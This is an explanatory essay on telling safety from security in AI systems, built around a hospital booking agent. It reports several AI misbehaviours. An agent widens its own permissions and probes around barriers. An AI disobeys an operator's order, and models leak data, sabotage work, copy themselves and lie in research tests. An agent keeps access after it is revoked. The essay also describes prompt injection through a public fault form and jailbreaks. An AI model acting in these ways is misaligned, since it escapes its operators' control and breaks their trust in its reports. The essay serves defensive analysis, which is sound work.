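Sometimes a measure that helps against accidents makes attacks easier. Ruault, Kolski and colleagues (2016), in *Résilience intégrée de la sécurité et de la sûreté des systèmes*, repeat an example from Piètre-Cambacédès: a building's doors should stay open in an accident so that people can get out, but they should stay shut to keep intruders out. Ruault and colleagues think engineers have to find a design that does both. For doors they often can, with a bar that opens the door only from the inside. It's less obvious what the hospital's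 agent should do if it loses contact with the server that stores its permissions. If it stops, patients can't book, and if it carries on, an attacker can free it from its restrictions by cutting a cable.

### Intent

Lin and colleagues separate safety from security by intent alone, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering intentional attacks. In their full definition, a secure system under attack preserves confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters anything without permission) and availability (it works when people need it). A security problem involves an asset worth attacking, an adversary and a vulnerability. In version (b) these are the appointments, the outsider and the public fault form.

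Intent affects the choice of tools. In their example of Alice's message to Bob, a checksum is enough to detect noise, but only a code with a secret key, called a message authentication code, stops a forger. This code also detects noise, since a garbled message won't match it, but defending against attackers in this way doesn't fully protect against accidents. Bob can use the code only to detect that something is wrong, whereas the error-correcting codes that engineers use against noise would let him repair a few garbled letters. And if Alice makes a mistake while writing the message, the message will still pass the check. Similarly, in version (a), the request to clear the closed clinic's bookings really did come from a member of staff, so the hospital could have authenticated every request and still lost the appointments.

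Jore (2019), in *The conceptual and scientific demarcation of security in contrast to safety*, observes that academic definitions often use intent to distinguish security from safety, but she questions whether it marks the boundary properly. One difficulty is that people can break a rule on purpose without meaning any harm. A nurse who lends a colleague her password to save time deliberately breaks a security rule, but she isn't attacking the hospital.

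Investigators also often can't find out what somebody intended. Suppose the fault report in version (b) came from a clerk at another hospital who had pasted in the wrong text, including an old instruction to delete a clinic's bookings. The agent would have read the same words, deleted the same appointments and left identical records. Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, the incident would change from a security failure to a safety failure because the clerk meant no harm. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson goes further and argues that intent hardly matters for preventing losses.

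Few cases involve only safety or only security. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) defines safety as freedom from accidents or losses and security as freedom from adversarial failures. Among connected devices and systems, it finds no direct safety element when someone obtains personal information, and no security element when a device injures somebody through a physical fault unrelated to its software. It treats all other cases as a combination of the two.

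### Four differences between the disciplines

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) compare safety and security more broadly in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. They describe four ways the two disciplines have tended to differ, without insisting on one definition, and argue that managing AI risks requires both, whatever they are called.

Safety work protects the outside world from the system, while security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. Qi and colleagues add that security is often a precondition for safety, because a security breach can lead to harm in the world.

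Safety and security differ in their *threat model*, the kind of trouble that people prepare for. Security specialists assume an adversary. Safety specialists have mostly worried about flaws and accidents, though Qi and colleagues say the safety field is increasingly concerned with adversaries. They also acknowledge a grey area, where some people send an AI system provocative messages out of curiosity or for fun. Their example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day because users had got it to post racist abuse.

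Safety specialists tend to ask how well a system performs on average, while security specialists tend to ask how badly it can perform in the worst case.

Aviation has separate rules for safety, which cover the condition of aircraft and the procedures for flying them, and for security, which cover passenger screening and cockpit doors. The two need different experts and budgets. Security can be overlooked when a framework doesn't mention it. For example, general quality rules already required American medical device manufacturers to manage risk, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress passed a law requiring them to.

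Liability may differ as well. Qi and colleagues suggest, with caveats, that an American company that released a model without safeguards could be liable for the harm the model caused. If the company had followed best practice and a user had deliberately bypassed the safeguards, a court might decide that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. Companies would then have a financial reason to describe failures as attacks, which is another argument for settling the definition before a failure occurs.

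### Average and worst cases

The difference in framing is probably the best reason to keep safety and security separate. Suppose the booking agent has a fault that makes it delete a clinic's appointments whenever a request contains a certain odd combination of words, and one ordinary request in a million contains it. The fault will cause about 10 failures in 10 million requests, and the hospital might decide to accept that.

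An attacker who knows the words can put them in every request. If he sends 1,000 requests, he causes 1,000 failures, although the fault is the same as before. The figure of one in a million described the requests that ordinary people happen to send, not requests chosen to cause failures.

He does have to find the words first. If he tried requests at random, he would need about a million attempts on average, and the hospital might notice them. But he only has to succeed once, and he may have a copy of the software to practise on at home.

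In symbols, let *L*(*d*, *x*) be the loss when a system of design *d* receives the request *x*. Somebody worried about accidents looks for the design that minimises the average loss over the requests people are likely to send:

min over *d* of E[*L*(*d*, *x*)]

Somebody worried about attacks looks for the design that minimises the greatest loss an attacker can cause with any request he is able to send:

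min over *d* of max over *x* of *L*(*d*, *x*)

Safety and security can favour different designs. Qi and colleagues cite research on adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples built to fool it. This can make the model harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Suppose there are two versions of the agent. The sharp version has the fault just described. The cautious version doesn't, but it mishandles one request in 1,000, whoever sends it. If the hospital gets 10 million ordinary requests and *n* requests from an attacker who knows about the fault, the sharp agent will fail about 10 + *n* times and the cautious one about 10,000 + *n*/1,000 times. With no attacker, the sharp agent fails about a thousandth as often as the cautious one, but once *n* exceeds about 10,000, it fails more often.

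The hospital can't estimate *n* from last year's records, because *n* depends on what attackers know and want. If the hospital buys the sharp agent and attackers learn of its fault, *n* will go up. For this reason, Qi and colleagues think statistics about past failures are much less useful in security than in safety.

Attackers can also make unlikely things happen together. *Safety Versus Security*, a blog post about the nuclear sector, explains that safety analysts usually study accidental events, such as equipment failures and natural disasters, one system at a time or in well-understood groups, while security analysts assume an intelligent adversary. Suppose the hospital has two safeguards, a confirmation step and a backup, and each is out of order one day in 1,000. If the faults are independent, both will be out on the same day about once in 2,700 years, but an attacker who can disable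 both will disable them together.

Safety and security also differ in what counts as success. People are pleased with a safety measure that prevents nine accidents in ten, but researchers tend to write off a security measure once they find a single attack that gets through it. Qi and colleagues think this leads people to dismiss safeguards unfairly. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests does reduce accidental harm, even though determined attackers can get round it. Similarly, watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-made, help readers when nobody is trying to remove them. They may not work against a skilled forger, because for any watermarked text there is another text with the same meaning and no watermark. Qi and colleagues complain that policymakers write rules suited to situations without an attacker and expect them to stop determined attackers.

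Evidence about safety should also last longer than evidence about security. According to *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020), engineers can often define a safety-critical system's environment and keep it within strict bounds. Once the system is certified, they expect the safety argument to hold until the system or its use changes significantly, whereas security arguments have to cope with faster change.

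This division works less well for AI agents than for railway signals. The hospital's agent reads whatever patients and staff type, so nobody can put strict bounds on its surroundings, and last year's average may be a poor guide even if no one attacks. Safety engineers also plan for the worst case when it is something like a meltdown, and Qi and colleagues accept that rare disasters can be missing from the statistics. Security teams use statistics too, such as how many employees click on a fake email. Using averages for safety and worst cases for security is therefore only a habit, and a sensible hospital would ask for both figures.

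### Which one contains the other

Some writers treat either safety or security as a branch of the other. Qi and colleagues report all the main ways of relating the two. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in a 2021 paper on unsolved problems in machine learning, treat many security problems as part of AI safety. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher, treats safety as part of AI security. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, distinguishes between alignment, system safety and security.

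Treating security as part of safety fits the broad sense of "safety" as freedom from serious loss, whatever the cause. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) takes this approach for AI agents. It uses "safety" as the broader term for preventing unacceptable outcomes, "whether accidental or adversarial", and limits "security" to protecting the system and its assets against adversaries.

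However, some security failures are hard to describe as safety failures. A rival who steals the agent's secret instructions has breached its security, but it would be odd to tell patients that their hospital had become less safe. The framework also lists safety failures, security failures and their interaction as possible sources of harm, which suggests that safety and security are related categories and that neither is part of the other.

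The opposite arrangement, making safety a branch of security, has some appeal for a security department. The department already has to keep the hospital's records accurate and available, and the agent's mistake in version (a) damaged both. But this arrangement would also make it a security problem when a diagnostic tool works badly for older women, even though nobody has attacked the tool and few doctors would think to report the problem to the security department.

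Khlaaf's division avoids both difficulties and also usefully keeps alignment separate. The agent that obediently leaves no room in the schedule for emergencies can be aligned and secure without being safe. The drawback is that somebody has to coordinate three sets of specialists.

In any hierarchy, people may forget the smaller category. Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security" in a 2023 technical report on one of Meta's Llama models, and none of the five referred to attacks on AI. A word count is weak evidence, since writers can discuss attacks under other names, but Qi and colleagues also found that such reports seldom systematically covered the models' weaknesses to attack.

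Another risk is that people use the same word but mean different things by it. The US National Science Foundation ran a grant programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems that expressly excluded research on securing those systems against adversaries. Researchers who thought of security as part of safety could have wasted a lot of time applying. Qi and colleagues worry that academics might call for "AI safety" laws, assuming they will cover attacks, and officials might write laws that cover only accidents.

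### Languages with one word for both

In everyday speech, many languages use one word for both safety and security. Chinese has *anquan*, and Russian has *bezopasnost*. Spiekermann, who writes about the ethics of computing, gives the examples of German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Swedish *säkerhet*.

Qi and colleagues describe how the distinction between safety and security mattered in nuclear diplomacy. The United States was often more willing to share methods of nuclear safety than of nuclear security, because explaining how it guarded its own plants could reveal their weak points. It therefore had to specify which it was offering, particularly to countries whose languages had one word for both. An international agreement on "AI safety" could be ambiguous in the same way.

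Zhao, who works in Wuhan, argues that Chinese engineers have to explain the difference between safety and security every time, not that they are unaware of it. Translated literally into Chinese, "safety-security co-assurance" becomes something like "safety-safety co-assurance". In Zhao's more serious example, a manufacturer argues that its self-driving car is safe because it has dealt with every hazard it identified. An attacker could defeat that argument by installing a false software update that changes how the car perceives the road. If the documents use *anquan* for both safety and security, reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and not how the car checks where its updates come from.

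Zhao proposes that engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security. Chinese diplomats use *anbao* for arrangements to guard people and premises. Laws and standards would keep their official names, at least for now. The reform seems modest and useful, but the example doesn't prove that vocabulary was to blame, because an English-speaking reviewer with separate words for safety and security could easily forget about the updates too.

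French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but writers use them in opposite senses. Ruault and colleagues use *sûreté* for protection against accidents and *sécurité* for protection against malice. The French announcement of *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, a book edited by Bieder and Pettersen Gould, reverses these meanings, so a contract written in French should define both terms.

### Applying the criteria

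The table sorts versions (a) and (b) and two harder cases by each criterion. In the first harder case, a bored teenager uses a jailbreak, a message that gets a model to drop its safeguards, to ask a chatbot how to build a bomb, and receives useless instructions. In the second, the member of staff has the booking agent cancel an enemy's operation. She has permission to cancel operations and doesn't need to trick the agent.

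| Case | By intent | By direction of harm |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The agent deletes too much | Safety | Safety |
| (b) A hidden instruction makes it delete appointments | Security | Both, as the outsider subverts the agent and the agent harms patients |
| The teenager's jailbreak | Unclear, because he broke the safeguard on purpose but meant no harm | Security, because only the safeguard suffers |
| The cancelled operation | Security, judging by her motive | Safety, because the system harms a patient and nobody has harmed the system |

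Versions (a) and (b) are fairly easy to classify. The criteria give the same result for (a), and they differ on (b) only in whether the second half of the story counts. Qi and colleagues would say that (b) begins as a security failure and leads to the kind of harm that safety work tries to prevent, which seems the most natural description. Version (c) can't go in the table until someone decides whether the agent itself can count as the adversary.

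People disagree about jailbreaks for the reason the table suggests. Critics say the bomb instructions a jailbroken model gives are naive and impractical, so the jailbreak does no harm. Qi and colleagues answer that, from a security point of view, the safeguard is itself something to protect. If a teenager can break it, it has failed, whatever the model then tells him. They wanted researchers to practise defending safeguards while models were still fairly harmless. Their argument has held up better than the critics', because models have become far more capable since 2024 and breaking the same safeguard may now give an attacker useful information.

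The critics do have a point about priorities. A hospital with a limited budget should first fix the safeguards that protect patients, and it can't identify those from the security point of view alone.

The definitions conflict most over misuse. Lin and colleagues call it a safety failure when somebody relies on a chatbot's mistaken medical advice, and the exploitation of a security weakness when somebody forces a chatbot to write malicious code. The cancelled operation fits neither description well. The harm was intended, so it doesn't look like a safety failure. But their definition of security covers attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations, and she used the agent as its makers intended. Calling her misuse an attack on the hospital's operations would widen the definition to include almost any malicious use of a computer.

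Qi and colleagues suggest a more practical way to divide misuse, based on what each defence has to withstand. Getting an AI system to refuse a plainly harmful request is traditionally safety work, and developers do it mostly by training. Making sure the system still refuses when somebody rewords the request, disguises it or tries a thousand variations is security work. A hospital that wants an agent to resist misuse therefore needs its supplier to report how often the agent refuses when people ask openly and how often it still refuses after a skilled attacker has spent a week trying to change its answer.

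## Analysing safety and security as one problem

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson thinks that intent hardly matters for preventing losses. Patients lose the same three hundred appointments whether the hospital's booking agent goes wrong through a misread request, as in version (a), or an outsider's trick, as in version (b). Leveson would start from that loss, rather than from which department should deal with the agent, and work backwards through everything that could cause it, treating the outsider as one possible cause among many.

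### Why intent might not matter

The 2020 version of Leveson's argument depends on defining "safety" broadly, as freedom from losses whatever their cause, which makes security part of safety. A loss is any unwanted event that the system's stakeholders decide to count, such as a death, a chemical spill, a failed space mission or a ruined reputation. American defence engineers began using this definition after the Second World War. Leveson accepts that no definition is right or wrong, but objects that narrower ones can hide solutions that would serve both safety and security.

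She also limits the word "hazard" to conditions that a system's designers can prevent. Flying too close to a mountain is a hazard, but the mountain itself is not, because the aircraft's designers can't do anything about it. She thinks a vulnerability is basically the same thing. The hospital's public fault form fits both words, since it can lead to a loss when a malicious stranger uses it.

Analysts consider intent only when they look for causes. Suppose an operator at a chemical plant leaves a valve open because the display shows it as closed. A sensor may have failed, or an intruder may have faked the reading. Leveson argues that the intruder adds another path to the same hazard but doesn't necessarily change how designers should block it.

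She thinks both professions have to change before they can work this way. With their older methods, safety engineers look mainly for broken parts, but a system that runs on software can cause an accident even when every part does exactly what its specification requires. Security specialists, in her view, concentrate too much on protecting information and on keeping intruders out, which has proved virtually impossible in connected systems.

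Her alternative is a model of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older models describe an accident as a chain of failures, each causing the next. STAMP describes it as a failure of control. A system has constraints, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft, and controllers are supposed to enforce them. A controller may be a person, a machine or an organisation. It gives commands, receives feedback and relies on a process model, which is its picture of what the thing it controls is doing. If the process model is wrong, a sensible controller can give a disastrous command.

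Mylius (2025) points out in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that "control" in this literature covers any constraint on behaviour, whereas in "AI control" research it means safeguards against a model that may be scheming. A speed limiter, a staff manual and a law are all controls in Leveson's broader sense.

### The brakes of an aircraft

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is STAMP's method for finding hazards. Leveson demonstrates it on the brakes an aircraft uses on the ground.

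1. *Losses and hazards.* The losses include deaths and damage to the aircraft. One hazard is that the aircraft slows down too little when it lands. Another is that it brakes unevenly and swerves towards something. A third is that it brakes during take-off after the point at which it is safer to carry on than to stop.

2. *The control structure.* Analysts draw a diagram of who or what commands what, and what feedback comes back. The pilots command a brake controller, which is mostly software, and the controller commands the hydraulics that press the brakes. The pilots can also work the hydraulics directly.

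3. *Unsafe control actions.* Analysts take each command and consider four ways it could be dangerous: nobody gives it when it is needed, somebody gives it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. Pilots are busy at touchdown, so they can set the controller to brake automatically. One unsafe control action is that they have set it and it doesn't brake.

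4. *Loss scenarios.* Analysts work out why that could happen. They first look for ordinary causes, then go round the same diagram and ask how an adversary could fake, delay, block or alter each signal.

The table shows some of the results of the fourth step.

| What goes wrong | By accident | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| The controller registers the aircraft as already stopped | The wheel speed reads zero for a moment while the anti-skid system is working | Somebody fakes the reading |
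| The controller registers the aircraft as still in the air | The wheels slide over a wet runway without turning fast enough | Somebody delays the signal or cuts the power to the sensors |
| The controller sends the command, but the brakes don't respond | An earlier command put the brakes into a mode that bypasses the controller | Somebody injects that command |

Only the last column is specific to security. Everything before it is the same whether the analysts are worried about rain or about hackers.

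Something like the second row happened in 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus landed on a wet runway at Warsaw. For several seconds its computers didn't register the landing, so they held back equipment that would have slowed the aircraft. It ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The computers had followed their designers' logic, so a search for broken parts would not have found the problem.

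Leveson analyses people in the same way as machines. For example, pilots might fail to switch off a faulty controller because their procedures don't include that step.

Leveson uses the Stuxnet attack on Iran's enrichment plants to argue that one measure can deal with both accidents and attacks. The loss was damage to the centrifuges, and the hazard was that they spun too fast. The constraint was therefore that they must never exceed a maximum speed, and the unsafe control action was an order to speed up when they were already at the maximum. A tired operator or a bug could have given that order, but an attacker did. Leveson recommends a mechanical limiter, or an analogue gauge that shows the true speed. The limiter is stronger because it works even if nobody is looking, and malicious software can't alter it.

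### The same steps for the hospital

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA to an AI agent that reschedules meetings. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to the user's colleagues, even though nobody has attacked the agent.

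They first list the people the agent affects and what each of them values, then define a loss for each value. For example, the user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. From this they derive a rule precise enough for a computer to enforce, which is that no email may contain details that should be kept from its recipient. A separate program would check each action before the agent could carry it out. It would block an email that broke the rule whether the agent had made a mistake or an attacker had asked for the information.

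The hospital can follow the same steps. Its losses include missed treatment and leaked records, and one hazard is that the agent can delete appointments that patients still need. In the control structure, staff send requests to the agent, the agent changes the bookings, and staff learn what it did from its reports. Its commands could be unsafe in all four ways:

- It doesn't delete a closed clinic's appointments, and patients travel to a locked door.
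- It deletes appointments that another clinic has taken over.
- It deletes an old appointment before securing the new one, and somebody else takes the slot.
- It stops halfway through moving a clinic, leaving patients on two lists.

The second of these happened in versions (a) and (b). In the accidental scenario, the agent took "clear the bookings" to mean all of them, and in the adversarial one, it took a stranger's text for an instruction. One rule covers both scenarios. The agent may not delete a future appointment unless the patient has a replacement or a member of staff has confirmed the deletion. A separate program between the agent and the bookings has to enforce this rule, because a misreading or a trick could also defeat a rule that was only another instruction to the agent. Locking the permissions file would have prevented version (c), and it would also stop an intruder who had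 taken over the agent.

Doshi and colleagues warn that people stop paying attention to confirmation requests when they receive too many. They propose that the program always block some actions, always require others, allow some without asking, and refer only the doubtful or high-stakes ones to a person. For example, the program could delete last year's appointments without asking, but someone would have to check the number before it deleted three hundred future ones.

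They tested a model of their design with Alloy, a tool that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people. This is encouraging, but they had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules, and the result depends on somebody having correctly labelled what is private. They also think the approach suits agents with a narrow task, since it is much harder to write down everything a general-purpose agent must not do.

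### Applying the method to AI loss of control

Since STAMP already treats accidents as failures of control, it seems a natural way to study loss of control over AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, by Barrett and colleagues, applies it to one simple arrangement, in which people supervise a system that contains an AI. The paper lists ways the AI could cause each part of the control loop to fail. For example, people may depend on the AI so much that they are unwilling to switch it off, may underestimate what it can do, or may react too slowly.

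They tried the list on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI reads suspects' messages and flags bomb threats. In one scenario, the agency orders it to flag every message that contains a certain word. The AI works out that the false alarms would overwhelm the staff, so it ignores the order. The staff notice and force it to comply. They regain control of the AI, but the false alarms make them more likely to miss a real bomb and so less able to prevent the loss they care about. Starting the analysis from losses can reveal this problem, whereas checking whether the AI obeys would make the correction look like a success.

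Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only systems in operation and only one loop, without groups of AI agents or AI systems that improve themselves. They didn't compare STPA with other methods, and they don't claim that any method can find every hazard. They also left out alignment and malicious people. Barrett and colleagues say that STPA applies equally well to security, but their study doesn't test this because it leaves out malicious people, which limits its support for Leveson's case.

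In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a typical AI developer that uses its own agent to write code. They count control as lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The words "in time" are useful because they make the definition depend on how quickly people can act.

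They used STPA to identify eight hazards, including safeguards that don't match what the model can do. A language model helped generate about 250 loss scenarios, and a second one sorted them into 35 general patterns. In several patterns, the safety team shuts the agent down too late, for example because it sees the problem at once but has to wait for approval, or because the warning sits in a queue. In another, staff withdraw a permission but the agent keeps the access because it still holds a login from before the change. The hospital should check for this after version (c), since correcting the permissions file might not be enough.

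They also used two related methods. The first looks for gaps in a plan of who controls what. It showed that developers' published documents name somebody who can expand a model's use before a full audit but nobody who can cut it back. The second, FRAM, shows how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause problems. It suggested that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code will tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

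Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, which describe how people are supposed to do the work, not how they do it. They didn't rank the hazards, and they accept that other analysts might have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards. They also warn that FRAM assumes everybody is doing their best, so it doesn't suit an agent trying to evade its monitors. Their combination of methods is therefore less unified than one would expect from Leveson's argument.

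Using a language model to write the scenarios creates a further risk. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help with safety analysis. Some of the hazards it identifies are mistakes, such as a report that goes out before anyone has resolved the errors in it. Another is an attack in which somebody tampers with the description of a system to steer the analysis. Listing both kinds of cause together is a small example of what Leveson recommends.

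### An adversary who changes tactics

Unlike rain, an attacker may study the brakes and look for a way round them. Stuxnet shows the difficulty. In 2013 the security company Symantec described an earlier version that closed valves to build up pressure in the centrifuges. A limit on the centrifuges' speed would not have prevented that.

The hospital's rule has the same weakness. It forbids the agent from deleting a future appointment without replacing it, so an attacker could have the agent move all three hundred appointments to a date five years away. Every patient would have a replacement appointment, but the clinic would still be empty on Monday. The agent is much less likely to do this by accident.

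Leveson could answer that excessive pressure is another hazard, and that a proper analysis would have listed it. Similarly, the hospital should have written its constraint in terms of what patients need, for example by limiting how far the agent may move an appointment. STPA also has one advantage against attackers, because it defines hazards under worst-case conditions rather than average ones.

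This answer is good but incomplete. A firm constraint is better than a filter that catches most attacks because, as Doshi and colleagues say, a persistent attacker may be able to tailor the attack to the defence. But constraints work only if the list is complete and the attacker can't interfere with whatever enforces them. Intent therefore matters more than Leveson allows. It may not change which losses people should prevent, but it does change how much harm a small omission causes.

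Including security also changes how often analysts have to repeat the work. *Safety and Security Co-Analyses* (Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević) reviewed methods for analysing the two together and found that these generally overlook how quickly security changes. Each new attack may require an update, and analysts then have to check whether the update has made the system less safe. Leveson's supporters can reasonably reply that the diagram makes this easier, because it shows which commands and signals an update affects. Analysts still need someone who knows what attackers can do, because finding out whether anybody could fake a reading may take a specialist weeks, even though listing the possibility in a table takes seconds.

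### Measures that conflict

A second objection is that safety and security measures can conflict, for example over whether a building's doors should stay open or shut. In *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, Menon and Vidalis list many places where conflicts are likely. The table gives five of them.

| Measure | From the safety side | From the security side |
|---|---|---|
| Installing an update | Engineers must check the changed system again | Waiting leaves a known weakness open |
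| Adding a second, different system as a backup | One fault is less likely to stop everything | There are more parts and suppliers to attack |
| Encrypting messages | It adds delay and one more thing that can fail | It protects sensitive data |
| Shutting down during an incident | A sudden stop can itself do harm | It may contain the attack |
| Telling everyone what went wrong | Others can avoid the same accident | Others may learn how to attack |

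The two professions may even disagree about whether to stop an incident. Safety engineers want to end any harm as soon as possible, while security specialists sometimes let an attack continue to learn from it or to protect something more valuable.

They also calculate risk differently. Safety engineers often multiply the likelihood of an event by its consequences, and Menon and Vidalis point out that this treats the two as independent. Suppose a flood has a 1 per cent chance each year of destroying equipment worth £1 million, so the expected annual loss is £10,000. If the hospital buys twice as much equipment, the expected loss doubles to £20,000, because the amount of equipment doesn't affect the chance of a flood. But more equipment makes the hospital a more attractive target for thieves. If doubling the equipment also doubles the chance of a theft, an expected loss of £10,000 from theft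 becomes £40,000. STPA avoids this mistake because it doesn't require analysts to estimate likelihoods, but the hospital will need some estimate when it decides which hazards to spend money on.

Conflicts between safety and security measures are arguably a reason to analyse the two together, because departments that work separately will find these conflicts late. Lisova and colleagues give the example of encryption that delays a message beyond the time limit that safety requires. Engineers who discover this at the start can choose a faster method, instead of having to redo much of the work after the system is built. According to *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026), researchers have combined STPA with an American government guide to security risks in order to detect such conflicts automatically.

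To resolve a conflict once it has been found, Menon and Vidalis suggest defence in depth, which means several overlapping layers of protection. Engineers choose the measure that is better for either safety or security, then add another layer to make up for the loss to the other. For instance, the hospital could install the agent's security updates immediately, without weeks of testing, and print Monday's clinic list every Friday in case an update breaks the bookings. The approach seems sensible, although Menon and Vidalis had not yet tried it in a case study. Sometimes no practical extra layer exists, and somebody has to decide which loss is worse. Leveson's method at least puts both losses on the same list for that person to see.

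### Whether joint analysis works better

Leveson says that researchers and companies have compared her approach with existing ones about a hundred times, and that it did better every time. Mylius describes a promising trial at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. Judging by the defects they found, an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. He acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found such defects too.

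Some of Leveson's hundred comparisons concern her approach to safety alone, and others concern safety and security together. STPA could easily be better than older methods at finding accidents even if one joint analysis were no better than two separate ones. The Google trial, for instance, was about reliability, so it supports the method but is hardly evidence for analysing safety and security together. A perfect record is also a little suspicious, because people are more likely to report a trial of a new method when it succeeds.

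Lisova and colleagues are much less enthusiastic in their review. They began with 13,711 search results from 2012 to 2017 and ended with 33 papers that proposed or discussed ways of analysing safety and security together. They classified 15 of these as testing the method in a case study, 12 as giving an example, 5 as offering only a sketch and 1 as reporting an empirical study. The five sketches include the 2013 paper in which Young and Leveson introduced a version of STPA for security. Lisova and colleagues conclude that many of the methods have not been extensively evaluated.

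They add that a joint method is generally more complex than separate ones, may take longer than two separate analyses, and requires companies to change more of what they do. The research also leans towards safety. Of the 33 papers, 14 considered security only because a breach could make a system unsafe, and none examined safety for the sake of security. A hospital that adopted a method with this focus might keep its patients safe but fail to protect their records. *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations* (2024) cites the review for this imbalance and calls for more studies of security.

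Lisova and colleagues similarly criticise Young and Leveson's 2013 method for covering tampering and interruptions but not secrecy. The calendar agent is a fair counterexample, since Doshi and colleagues used STPA to find a leak of private information. Leveson's definition allows analysts to list a leak as a loss, but they have to remember to do it.

The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other. The review stops in 2017, covers only the early stages of design and leaves out unpublished company trials, which may include many of Leveson's comparisons. But outsiders can't check unpublished trials, so the review deserves more weight on whether the case for joint analysis has been made, though it doesn't show that joint analysis is worse.

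Lisova and colleagues consider it an open question whether joint methods find hazards and vulnerabilities at least as well as separate ones. A direct test would be to give two teams the same system and the same amount of time. One team would analyse safety and security together, and the other would split into two groups and compare notes at the end. Attackers and ordinary users would then try to find what each team had missed. Meanwhile, the hospital's safety and security staff could reasonably share one list of losses and one diagram of the booking system, and leave the adversary's column to people who know how to break in.

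## Classifying cases in which the AI itself acts against its operators

Nobody meant any harm when the hospital's booking agent widened its own permissions in version (c), so the case resembles an accident. Unlike a burst pipe, though, an agent can look for a way around a control meant to stop it.

A barrier is much less useful against an agent that searches for a way around it than against one that gets past by accident. Suppose there are 100 ways to reach the rota without permission, all equally easy to stumble on, and the hospital blocks 99 of them. An agent that only stumbles will get through a hundredth as often as before, but one that tries each way in turn will eventually find the one that is still open.

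One answer is that such cases are safety problems, because they begin with a design fault. Another is that they are security problems, because defenders face an opponent that adapts. A third is that they are both, and need separate measures to remove the cause and contain the damage.

### A fault in the design

Lin and colleagues define security in terms of intentional attacks, so by their definitions an AI that does harm nobody wanted is a safety failure. The OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents*, a blog post that doesn't represent the organisation's official view, divides incidents the same way.

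This answer directs attention to the cause. If training has taught a model to cheat when a task gets hard, the model may keep looking for new ways to cheat after the hospital blocks the old ones, because only the developer can change what the model has learned.

However, people who treat a case as an accident may test for it as they would for other accidents. They could give the agent a month of ordinary requests and find nothing wrong, because none gave it a reason to open the permissions file.

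They may also omit information that security teams need. According to the OECD post, these teams want to know how easily somebody could exploit a weakness and how many attackers already know about it, to help them decide whether to publicise it or keep it secret until there is a fix. These facts matter even if an AI found the weakness while trying to be helpful, because a criminal could use it the next day. The post therefore recommends a clear way to escalate a safety incident to a security incident.

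### An opponent inside the organisation

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that the US government should treat the AI models it uses for sensitive work as insider risks. An insider risk is the risk that someone with authorised access does harm. The official US definition covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so it includes careless employees as well as spies. Under this definition, an AI counts as an insider risk if it has authorised access and takes actions that can cause damage, so nobody has to work out whether it meant any harm.

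In research settings, models have leaked information, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Some have also lied about what they did. Pistillo and colleagues accept that models may not behave this way outside tests designed to provoke them. They want the government to prepare anyway, because it is giving models so much access. More than 1.3 million people have used GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, and models now run on classified networks. Yet most official rules on insiders refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so the programmes based on them may overlook AI.

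Some security researchers already count misaligned AI as part of their subject. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) includes misalignment that emerges without any "attack event", but excludes the use of AI to write malicious software. Lin and colleagues' definitions do nearly the reverse.

The insider argument is better at showing who should handle a case than what kind of case it is. An employee who emails a secret file to the wrong address is an insider risk, and the security department would need to follow up, but she has not attacked her employer. A security department could likewise handle misbehaving AI systems without anyone classifying them as attackers.

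### Separate measures for cause and containment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach to preventing AI from severely harming humanity. It groups risks by which measures would help, and therefore by who, if anyone, has bad intent. The table gives its four areas with examples from the hospital, though the hospital's losses are far smaller than those the paper covers.

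| Area | What happens | Main driver | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the AI do harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A member of staff has the agent cancel an enemy's operation |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | The agent hides a change that it knows staff have forbidden |
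| Mistakes | The AI does harm without realising it | The real world is complex | The agent deletes appointments that it takes for old ones |
| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or AI systems do harm together, and no single AI is at fault | Incentives and culture | Several hospitals' agents overbook a shared scanner, each expecting the others to cancel |

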